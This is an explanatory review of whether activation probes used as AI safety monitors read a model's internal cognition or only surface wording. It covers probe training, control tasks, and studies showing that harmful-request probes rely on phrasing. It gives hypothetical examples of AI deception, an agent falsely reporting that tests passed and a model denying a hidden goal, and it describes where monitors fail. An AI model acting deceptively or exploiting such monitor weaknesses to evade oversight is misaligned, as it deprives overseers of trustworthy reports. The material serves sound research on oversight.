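# Do activation monitors read a model's own cognition or surface features of the text?

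## What an activation monitor is and what it could be reading

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal numbers while the model processes text and reports whether, for example, a request is harmful, an answer is deceptive, or the model has recognised a test. AI companies already run such monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built one to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. That work informed the monitors now running in Gemini, Google's main language model.

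An activation monitor needs little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations and the monitor only does a little arithmetic on them. It might also detect lies that the text doesn't reveal, since a model that lies well writes nothing suspicious but may still have activations that show it is lying. Whether a monitor detects such lies, or only what an ordinary text classifier would find, depends on what it has learned to detect and on how researchers tested it.

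### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by looking up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer adds two things to the vector h at every position, as Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic is:

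h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, weighting each position by its computed relevance. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The running total at a given layer and token is the activation. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

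The word "bank" has the same starting vector in every sentence. In "the river burst its bank", attention can bring information from "river" into the activation at "bank", which then represents the edge of a river rather than a lender. This can't happen in "the bank of the river", because these models read from left to right. The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally. The model can combine the two words only from "river" onward. Only the activation at the last token can therefore draw on the whole text.

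### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build one for deceptive answers, a researcher collects some thousands of transcripts, labels each one y = 1 (deceptive) or y = 0 (honest), runs the language model over them and saves the activation h at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum of the entries of h:

score = w·h + b

Training changes only the probe's weights w and constant b, not the language model. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and training minimises the logistic loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], over all the transcripts. For a deceptive transcript, a probe that outputs p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that outputs p = 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Each training step adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w, which moves the weights towards the activations of deceptive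 transcripts that the probe scored too low and away from those of honest transcripts it scored too high. The probe therefore learns whichever direction in the activations best separates the two sets of transcripts, whether or not that direction represents deception.

The researcher has to choose which layer the probe reads. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, searches over layers and types of classifier on separate validation data. Picking the best layer on the test data would overstate the probe's performance, and *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by selecting the layer using only the training data.

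Probes also differ in which tokens they read. Some read the last token of the text, and others read the token at which the model answers a follow-up question such as "did you lie?". Many average the activations over all N tokens, h̄ = (h₁ + … + h_N)/N. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that the average can recover signal that no single position keeps, because each activation holds earlier context only in compressed form. Averaging works less well in long texts, where one harmful sentence among thousands of harmless ones barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues therefore also built probes that use the highest-scoring token instead of the average.

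A monitor needs a threshold to act on a score. A lower threshold catches more deception but raises more false alarms. *Did you lie?* sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary completions.

### Measuring how well it works

Suppose a probe gives four deceptive transcripts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores above a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here, and the deceptive transcript scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

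Balanced accuracy does need a threshold. At 0.5, the probe flags three of the four deceptive transcripts (75%) and correctly passes four of the five honest ones (80%), so its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 77.5%. Plain accuracy can mislead when deception is rare. If 99 transcripts in 100 are honest, a monitor that never flags any is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

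Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of deceptive transcripts the probe catches when the researcher limits the share of honest transcripts it may flag. If the probe may flag one honest transcript in five, it catches three of the four deceptive ones. If it may flag none, the threshold has to rise above 0.7, and the probe catches two.

In practice, the false-positive rate is often capped at 1% because a deployed monitor reads a great deal of innocent text. At that rate, monitors with similar AUROCs can differ widely in recall. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) tested probes on AI agents that pursued a hidden side task. On one of its two benchmarks, the best AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points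 more of the sabotage steps than a language model monitoring the same agent.

### Surface features, meaning and model-specific state

A probe could be reading the model's own cognition, only surface features of the text, or one of many things in between, so three levels describe the possibilities better than the usual two.

Suppose a coding agent tells its user "all tests passed", but a log earlier in the conversation shows three failures. A deception probe might flag this claim because the deceptive transcripts in its training data were longer or used phrases such as "rest assured" more often. Those are surface features, and a classifier that only counts words could use them. The probe might instead respond to the contradiction between the claim and the log, which is part of the text's meaning. A careful reader can see that contradiction, but word counts will miss it. If there were no log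 and the agent gave a wrong answer to an obscure factual question, the text alone would not show whether it lied or made a mistake. That depends on a model-specific state, namely what this particular model has learned.

Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish the last two cases in their definitions. They call a falsehood contextual when the conversation contains clear evidence against the model's claim, and introspective when labeling it requires further knowledge about the model. They treat falsehoods about well-known facts separately, where it hardly matters which model is speaking.

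Meaning is hard to classify as either a surface feature of the text or part of the model's cognition. To register that the agent's claim contradicts the log, the model has to connect two passages that may be thousands of tokens apart and work out that they cannot both be true. It seems fair to call this computation part of the model's cognition, and a probe that reads the result is in that sense reading the model's cognition. But another language model, or a patient human, would reach the same conclusion from the same conversation. The probe has then detected something about the conversation, through the model's understanding of it, but nothing that distinguishes this model from any other competent reader.

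### What follows from h = f(x; θ)

An activation is the output of a fixed calculation on two inputs, the text x and the model's weights θ:

h = f(x; θ)

A single model's weights θ are fixed, so the text completely determines the activation and the probe's score. Some labels, such as "this request asks for malware", also depend only on the text. Any probe or text classifier that predicts such a label perfectly has computed a function of the text, so high accuracy on the label cannot show that the probe read anything beyond the text.

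*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this for grammatical labels and BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The proof uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a sentence cannot add information about a label, so BERT's activations contain no more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. They contain the same amount if no two sentences produce the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

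*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the kind of transformer that today's chatbots use, different prompts give different activations at the last token, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. In billions of tests on six models, no two prompts gave the same activations. The paper also presents an algorithm that rebuilds the exact text from the activations at one layer. It works one token at a time, trying candidates for the next token and keeping the one whose activation matches. The activations therefore contain the meaning of the text, along with every accident of wording and length that a probe might exploit.

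*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a good reply to Pimentel and colleagues, who partly anticipated it by granting that a model may make information easier to extract. It compares an encrypted document with its plain version. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain version. A language model likewise makes information easier to use, so the fair measure is how much a simple probe can use. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline, such as the bare word vectors, and another on the baseline and the activation together. The difference in performance measures what the activation adds to the baseline.

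The reply justifies probing as a way to study what a model works out from its input. The other point still holds, because information that the model has made easier to reach was already in the text. To show that a probe reads a model-specific state, researchers need labels that the text does not determine. Such labels can vary between models, for example when one model knows the capital of Burkina Faso and another does not. They can also vary between runs of the same model, because tokens are sampled randomly. If a model answers a question correctly in six runs out of ten, no one can tell which six from the question alone. The activation at the end of the question is identical in all ten runs, so it cannot distinguish them either, but it can encode the probability of a correct answer, which is a fact about this model.

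Such labels can still be guessed from the text. A text classifier trained on one model's record of right and wrong answers will learn that the model tends to fail on obscure people and long sums, and may predict its failures well without access to its internals. So researchers compare the probe with a text baseline trained on the same labels, and how much the result shows depends on whether the comparison is fair. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes for coming events in a story, cuts off the text baseline's input at the character where the activation was taken, and claims an advantage only when the probe beats two different text representations. The paper notes that even this does not show that the information is absent from the text, since a stronger text classifier might have found it.

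Other comparisons give the probe and the text-based baseline different information. *Why2Speak* probes for a model's decision whether to intervene. Its probes beat a word-count classifier modestly before the model reasons and by a wide margin afterward. But the classifier read only the prompt, while the later activations also reflect the model's written reasoning, which a text classifier could have read too. The language-model judge in *Did you lie?* works without the system prompt, the operator's opening instructions, so that it cannot see any order to lie. Where the model's own context included that order, its activations carry that information, and a probe may outperform the judge only because it had access to more text.

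### Two identical denials

Holding the text fixed removes this difficulty. Suppose a company trains model A to promote a brand of printer and model B to promote an airline, and trains both to keep this secret. A user asks each model, in the same words, whether it has a hidden goal of promoting the printers. Each replies "No, I don't," which is a lie from A but true from B.

A text classifier must give model A's lie and model B's truth the same score because they are the same string, so its AUROC is 0.5. The activations f(x; θ_A) and f(x; θ_B) can still differ because the models have different weights. Suppose they are (0.4, 1.3) for A and (0.4, −0.9) for B. A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 then scores the lie at 1.3 and the truth at −0.9, which raises the AUROC to 1 using only the difference between the models.

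It need not come from anything to do with lying, however. Training leaves traces all over a model's activations, and the probe might have learned only to tell A from B. A second question, about the airline, guards against this:

| | Denies promoting the printers | Denies promoting the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (printers) | lie | true |
| Model B (airline) | true | lie |

Now the model's identity is as useless as the wording, since each model lies once and tells the truth once. A score that adds a part for the model to a part for the question does not help either. Model A's lie outscores its own true denial only if the printer question adds more than the airline question, but then model B's lie scores below its own true denial. The same happens when the two models are compared on a single question. Of the four pairs of a lie and a truth, the lie scores higher in exactly two (or there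 are ties), so the AUROC is again 0.5. To do better, the probe must find some trace in the activations of whether the goal in the question matches the model's own. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a real experiment with identical denials, and their probe distinguished the lies from the truths.

### When the difference matters

A filter for harmful content needs only the text. Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, which is a fact about the prompt. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It is not a problem that a text reader could do the same job, but the probe does need to track meaning rather than surface features, because one that relies on wording or length will fail when these change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts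 did badly on long ones.

A claim about what a model believes or intends is different from a claim about what its text means. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may be doing this, or it may be responding by reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. The transcript would look the same either way, so a probe that reads only the meaning of the text cannot distinguish the two cases.

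Researchers who want to test for the difference first need labels that mark it, and such labels are hard to get. Hollinsworth and colleagues settle for labeling knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. In some cases they establish what the model believes by asking the question again without the pressure to lie. If the answer changes, they count the first one as a knowing falsehood. Smith and colleagues object to this kind of inference because a prompt can sometimes change what the model believes, in which case the answer under pressure was honest. I don't expect either side to be right in every case, since some prompts may change the model's belief and others may not.

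Reading a belief or a goal from the activations also does not show that the model acts on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a probe detects a correlation between activations and a property, and that the model may not use what the probe finds. Random-label controls, which measure how much a probe can memorise, do not address this problem. Researchers address it with steering, in which they add or remove the probe's direction in the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

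## Part-of-speech probes and the control task

Random-label controls come from research on grammar. In the late 2010s, researchers trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations, and the best reached about 97% accuracy. This suggested that the models had learned grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the probes had instead learned the task themselves. If an activation reveals which word it belongs to, a probe can memorise from its training data that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is a noun. It would then score well even if the model did not represent parts of speech.

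### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang tested this by keeping the activations and the type of probe but replacing the labels. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word carries one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For their control task, they assigned each distinct word one tag at random, with common tags more likely, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "run" is a verb in some sentences and a noun in others, but if it was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every training and test sentence. They then trained a new probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.

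The language model cannot have learned these tags, which have nothing to do with language. To predict them, the probe has to identify the word from the activation and match it to the tag that word had in the training data. It can only guess the tags of words that did not occur there. Selectivity compares the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

A probe with low selectivity could have learned the real tags by memorising each word's tag, but low selectivity does not prove that it did.

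Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a two-layer recurrent language model that predates most transformers. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent and their selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.1 |
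| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the three types of probe do almost equally well on the real tags. But the probes with hidden layers, which are small neural networks, learn the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Their 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar in a complex way that a linear probe misses. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular remedy at the time, but it did not help.

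A probe on ELMo's layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than one on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from layer 1, so a probe there can rely more on the word's identity.

The last row of the table supports this. It shows the results for a linear probe on recurrent layers with random weights, which received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. Compared with this probe, the one on layer 2 was 10.5 points less accurate on the random tags but 0.3 points more accurate on parts of speech. Since it could not identify words as easily, it must have relied more on something that ELMo had learned about their use in context. The small difference in part-of-speech accuracy therefore doesn't mean that layer 2 had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

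### Objections to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Their own results complicate this, since the same linear probe scored 65.2% on random tags with one set of activations and 75.7% with another. Li, Cotterell and Sachan raised this objection explicitly in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). They trained probes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been the same on both, but it fell from 69.6% on GPT-2 to 45.7% on the copy for a probe with hidden layers, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe.

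Li and colleagues ran this test because the usual controls gave conflicting results for their own method, which trains a prefix added to GPT-2's input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. The method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it memorises the most. Yet on the random copy of GPT-2 it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. The probe with hidden layers got 47.9%. Low selectivity can thus reflect either a powerful probe or activations from which words are easy to identify, so selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

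Pimentel and colleagues object to asking whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has learned the task. A probe cannot create information that its input lacks, so they think both can be true. They recommend using the most accurate probe researchers can build, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. They also question penalising probes for memorising, since memorising is part of knowing any language. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising.

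Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction by splitting the probe's average loss into parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A probe's expected loss is H(T) − I(T; R) + KL. H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag T before seeing the activation R, I(T; R) is the mutual information between them, and KL measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the best possible ones. The loss is therefore lower when the activations are more informative or when the probe fits them better. KL is never negative, so a low loss on new text always requires informative activations, as Pimentel and colleagues hold. But when researchers compare two layers, the one with the lower loss may just be the one that the probe fits better.

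Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions as an alternative to the control task. A control function keeps the real tags but removes information from the activations, for example by replacing each one with a vector that is the same wherever the word occurs. In English, the initial uncertainty about a tag was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and 0.39 bits with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, so context contributed only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in just five of the eleven languages tested. This comparison is more useful for judging activation monitors because it measures what the activations add to a simpler reading of the text.

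Zhu and Rudzicz offer only weak evidence that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent, a claim Belinkov repeats in his review. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlations between the two measures were only 0.09 to 0.16 in the three languages studied. The mathematical argument also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This is false in Hewitt and Liang's task, because each word always gets the same label and the word can be identified from the activation.

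### Models with random weights

Untrained networks can also serve as a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT that have random weights. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing, but none beat the probes on the random copies by a statistically significant margin. In classifying parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers beat the random copies by such a margin.

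A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. Comparing the probe's scores on the trained model and a random network therefore shows how much training contributed. As the paper points out, a layer that scores no better than the random network does not necessarily lack grammatical information, since much of that information is already in the word vectors.

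This control can catch a problem that shuffled labels miss. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes Pythia, a family of open language models, at different stages of training. On tasks that involve comparing two numbers, the probes already scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the model had learned anything. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56, so that control did not reveal the problem. The probe probably learns a value for each number from its token. For instance, if 97 is the larger number in most of its pairs, the probe can often be right even if the model has not compared the two numbers. The paper therefore does not count these scores as evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

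A probe scoring higher on a trained model than on a random network is weak evidence that it reads a state specific to that model, because any other trained model would also make the meaning of the text easier to decode.

### Control tasks for longer texts

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Activation monitors present the same difficulty, because a label such as "deceptive" applies to an entire transcript. A transcript usually occurs only once, so there is no recurring word to assign a random label to. Researchers have to find some other recurring feature that a probe could exploit.

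In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the surface feature at issue is position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas let a model reason step by step about a question and save the activation at each token of its reasoning. They then insert each activation into a second run, in which the model has to answer the same question immediately. They label the activation "recovering" if the second run gives the right answer and "failed" otherwise. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

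Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas test for this with two controls. One assigns the same random label to all activations at a given position, much as Hewitt and Liang assigned a random label to each word. Selectivity, the difference in AUROC between the probe and a control, averaged 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen.

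The other control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate but the labels no longer match the questions. A probe trained on these labels can beat chance only by predicting each position's success rate. These probes reached 0.552 and 0.532, which gives mean selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263 before rounding. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes.

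This rules out position as the full explanation, but the probe could still be relying on the wording of the question. Some questions are easier than others, and a probe that identified the easy ones from their wording would also beat the shuffled control, because shuffling separates the labels from their questions. A text classifier given the question and the reasoning so far might make similar predictions.

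Other studies shuffle the labels across all examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for a three-way label about the evidence available to a model. Across thirteen models, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, where chance is 0.333. This is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. A probe that memorises well gets a high score on their random labels, because those labels follow a rule that also holds in the test data. With fully shuffled labels, even a very powerful probe should score close to chance on new examples.

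Full shuffling is still useful for measuring the score a procedure produces when there is nothing to detect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses it because even a meaningless direction can score above 0.5 when the best result is picked from many layers.

### Selective probes can still read only the text

None of these label controls tests whether the real label is predictable from the wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a classifier that only counted words predicted the labels of 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels. The difference of 0.478 is close to the maximum of 0.5, even though the classifier used no activations. A probe with the same scores would look highly selective while finding nothing that word counts had missed.

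High selectivity may indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property, as the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* says, but the text may encode it just as plainly. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed, compared with 10.6% with shuffled labels, a margin of 53 points. A classifier based on word counts reached 54.6%, only 9 points below the probe.

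The two kinds of control can also give different results for the same probes. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five models for facts about characters in short stories, such as whether someone acted intentionally. They report that the probes beat the shuffled-label control in all five models but beat word counts across most layers in only three. Even in those three, as in *Why2Speak*, only the probes had access to the models' written reasoning.

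Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, argues that researchers need both a random-label control and the strongest classifier they can build from surface differences in the text. Braun used probes to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions. Prior training is a fact about the model, but the questions it trained on are often older than the comparison questions and differ in topic and style. After correcting for such differences, Braun found no reliable sign of prior exposure, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions.

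## Probes for harmful requests compared with word counts

Differences in topic and style cause the same problem for probes that detect harmful requests. Researchers usually take harmful examples from one collection and harmless ones from another, so a probe can learn any difference between the two. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that such probes mostly learn typical phrasing and alarming words instead of harmfulness.

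### High accuracy that did not carry over

Wang and colleagues tested seven open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Their probe is a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes where it leaves the widest gap. It takes as input the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token. They trained each probe on one of seven collections of harmful prompts and one of four collections of harmless prompts, using at most 500 prompts from each. Two of the harmless collections, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions, and the other two contain factual questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

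The probes did much worse on new datasets. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three probes trained on Alpaca and one dataset of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
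| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts the probe caught. Random guessing would catch half. The probes caught fewer because they labelled most unfamiliar prompts benign, which may also explain their high scores on Dolly. Relying on grammatical form is one shortcut that could produce this pattern. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of commands, so a probe that only distinguished questions from commands would do well on familiar data but label the harmful commands in AdvBench benign.

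Probing a different layer made little difference. In the three models where Wang and colleagues tried this, even probes on the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text, were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. No layer's probe caught half of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Yet when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The models could recognise harmful requests, but the probes could fit their training data without drawing on that ability.

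### Naive Bayes

Wang and colleagues then checked whether a classifier that sees only words could match the probes on familiar data. They used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word in the prompt:

score = log[P(harmful) / P(benign)] + Σ n_w · log[P(w | harmful) / P(w | benign)]

Here n_w is the number of times the word w occurs in the prompt, and P(w | harmful) is the fraction of words in the harmful training prompts that are w. If "illegally" is 20 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, each occurrence adds log 20, or about 3, to the total. A prompt is classified as harmful if its total is positive. Other versions count sequences of two or three words.

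Classifiers that used only word counts were 84% to 100% accurate, and exceeded 95% for most pairs of collections. Vocabulary alone is almost enough to predict the label, so a probe's 98% accuracy on the same data is no evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

### Harmless prompts in a harmful frame

To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with similar-sounding harmless ones, while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "bomb" might become "book". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the swapped prompts to remove the original phrasing. The table gives the accuracy in percent on AdvBench for probes that used Alpaca as the harmless collection.

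| Model | Original prompts (harmful) | Swapped (harmless) | Swapped and paraphrased (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The correct label for a swapped prompt is "benign", so an accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe raised a false alarm on 75.6% of the harmless prompts. The paper confuses this point by also saying that a probe that detected harmfulness should do much worse on the swapped prompts, which would be true only if the correct label were still "malicious". But the paper treats the high scores in the paraphrase results as a recovery, which makes sense only if the correct label is "benign".

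Most of the probes' verdicts stayed the same after the swap made the requests harmless, which is good evidence that the probes relied heavily on phrasing. The swapped words also mattered, since about a quarter of the verdicts changed.

The paraphrase test is weaker because these probes tend to label any unfamiliar prompt benign, so they might have labelled the paraphrases benign just because the style was new. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too would have tested this. If the probes had also labelled those benign, the recovery would not be evidence that they recognise harmless content.

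In a third test, Wang and colleagues ran the probes on the safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark. These are harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful.

### Equal accuracy with different features

Naive Bayes came close to the probes, but this does not prove that the probes count words, because two classifiers can score the same while using different features. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared an activation readout with word counts at detecting unsafe text and breaches of regulations, on eleven datasets that were each held out of training in turn. Both methods had an average AUROC of 0.728, but their scores on individual datasets differed widely. On one set of regulatory cases, the readout scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523, while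 on a set about law, the readout scored 0.549 and word counts 0.865.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tests the inference more directly, using pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic and in a similar form. One request might ask for help adapting malware for an attack, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained probes on five models, as well as two text classifiers, using the same 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, then applied them all unchanged to 70 such pairs.

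| Classifier | AUROC on ordinary test data | AUROC on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Character counts | 0.987 | 0.567 |

On the ordinary data, the probes and the text classifiers appear to perform almost equally well. On the pairs, the text classifiers perform close to chance and the probes do better, so the probes must have learned something that word counts don't capture. But the boundary they learned was still wrong, since at the threshold Schwarz had set on the original data, they blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs.

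The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, far fewer than the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues report, so alarming words alone do not trigger every probe. Schwarz's probes seem to respond to dangerous topics. An authorised malware analysis has the same dangerous topic as an attack, while a question about killing a Python process only has an alarming word.

Training on the matched pairs themselves raised the probes' scores on held-out pairs to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models Schwarz tested. But the same training raised the score of a classifier based on word counts to 0.955, so the wording of the pairs could also largely predict the label. Schwarz found no measurable improvement from adding activation scores to a text classifier's predictions.

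### Building a fair word-count baseline

Comparing a probe with a text baseline can be unfair to either one. If alarming words appear only in the harmful class, word counts look as good as any other method. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that read activations, dropped one of its safety tests because word counts and a linear activation reader both solved it. But if the text classifier is weak or has too little training data, the probe looks better than it is.

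*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is a good example of how to design this comparison. The study trains probes and text classifiers on XSTest, which contains safe and harmful prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in questions about a Python process and about a person. Each round of testing holds out one type of safe prompt along with its harmful counterparts, so no classifier can succeed by memorizing how a particular word was used. The text classifiers are the same kind of linear classifier as the probes and train on the same prompts, but they use counts instead of activations. Tsatsos tries text classifiers based on single words, word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length, and compares the probes with the best one.

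The text classifier, which used character sequences, had an AUROC of 0.728. Probes on four models scored 0.878 to 0.931 and outperformed it in every round. Their advantage was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. For one model, the difference was within the margin of error. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not.

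Thresholds carried over even less well than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so their probes may also have ranked harmful prompts better than the collapse in accuracy suggests.

Lee and Kondor (2026) show in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that the result also depends on what the classifier has to detect. They trained probes on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and moved them to a smaller one by aligning the two models' activations, without labels from the smaller model. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of word counts on a standard test set and on one where both classes have a similar vocabulary.

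| Property | Word counts, standard | Probe, standard | Word counts, matched vocabulary | Probe, matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.969 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Moderation | 0.867 | 0.836 | 0.725 | 0.767 |

The probes clearly outperform word counts on sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" means the opposite of what its words suggest. Word counts are better at detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), even when the vocabulary is matched. Moving the probe to another model may have reduced its accuracy, but even in the original model it scored 0.974, slightly below word counts on the standard test. When Lee and Kondor removed every test prompt containing any of the 50 most indicative words, no jailbreaks remained.

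They also show that a text classifier improves with more examples. On toxicity, word counts scored 0.668 with 25 labelled examples, 0.836 with 500 and 0.904 with about 5,000. A word-count classifier has no weight for a word that wasn't in its training examples, whereas a language model has already learned which words have similar meanings. The small training sets used by Schwarz (200 prompts) and Tsatsos (450) therefore favour the probes. This advantage is useful for building a filter, but it comes from general knowledge of language that any other trained model could supply.

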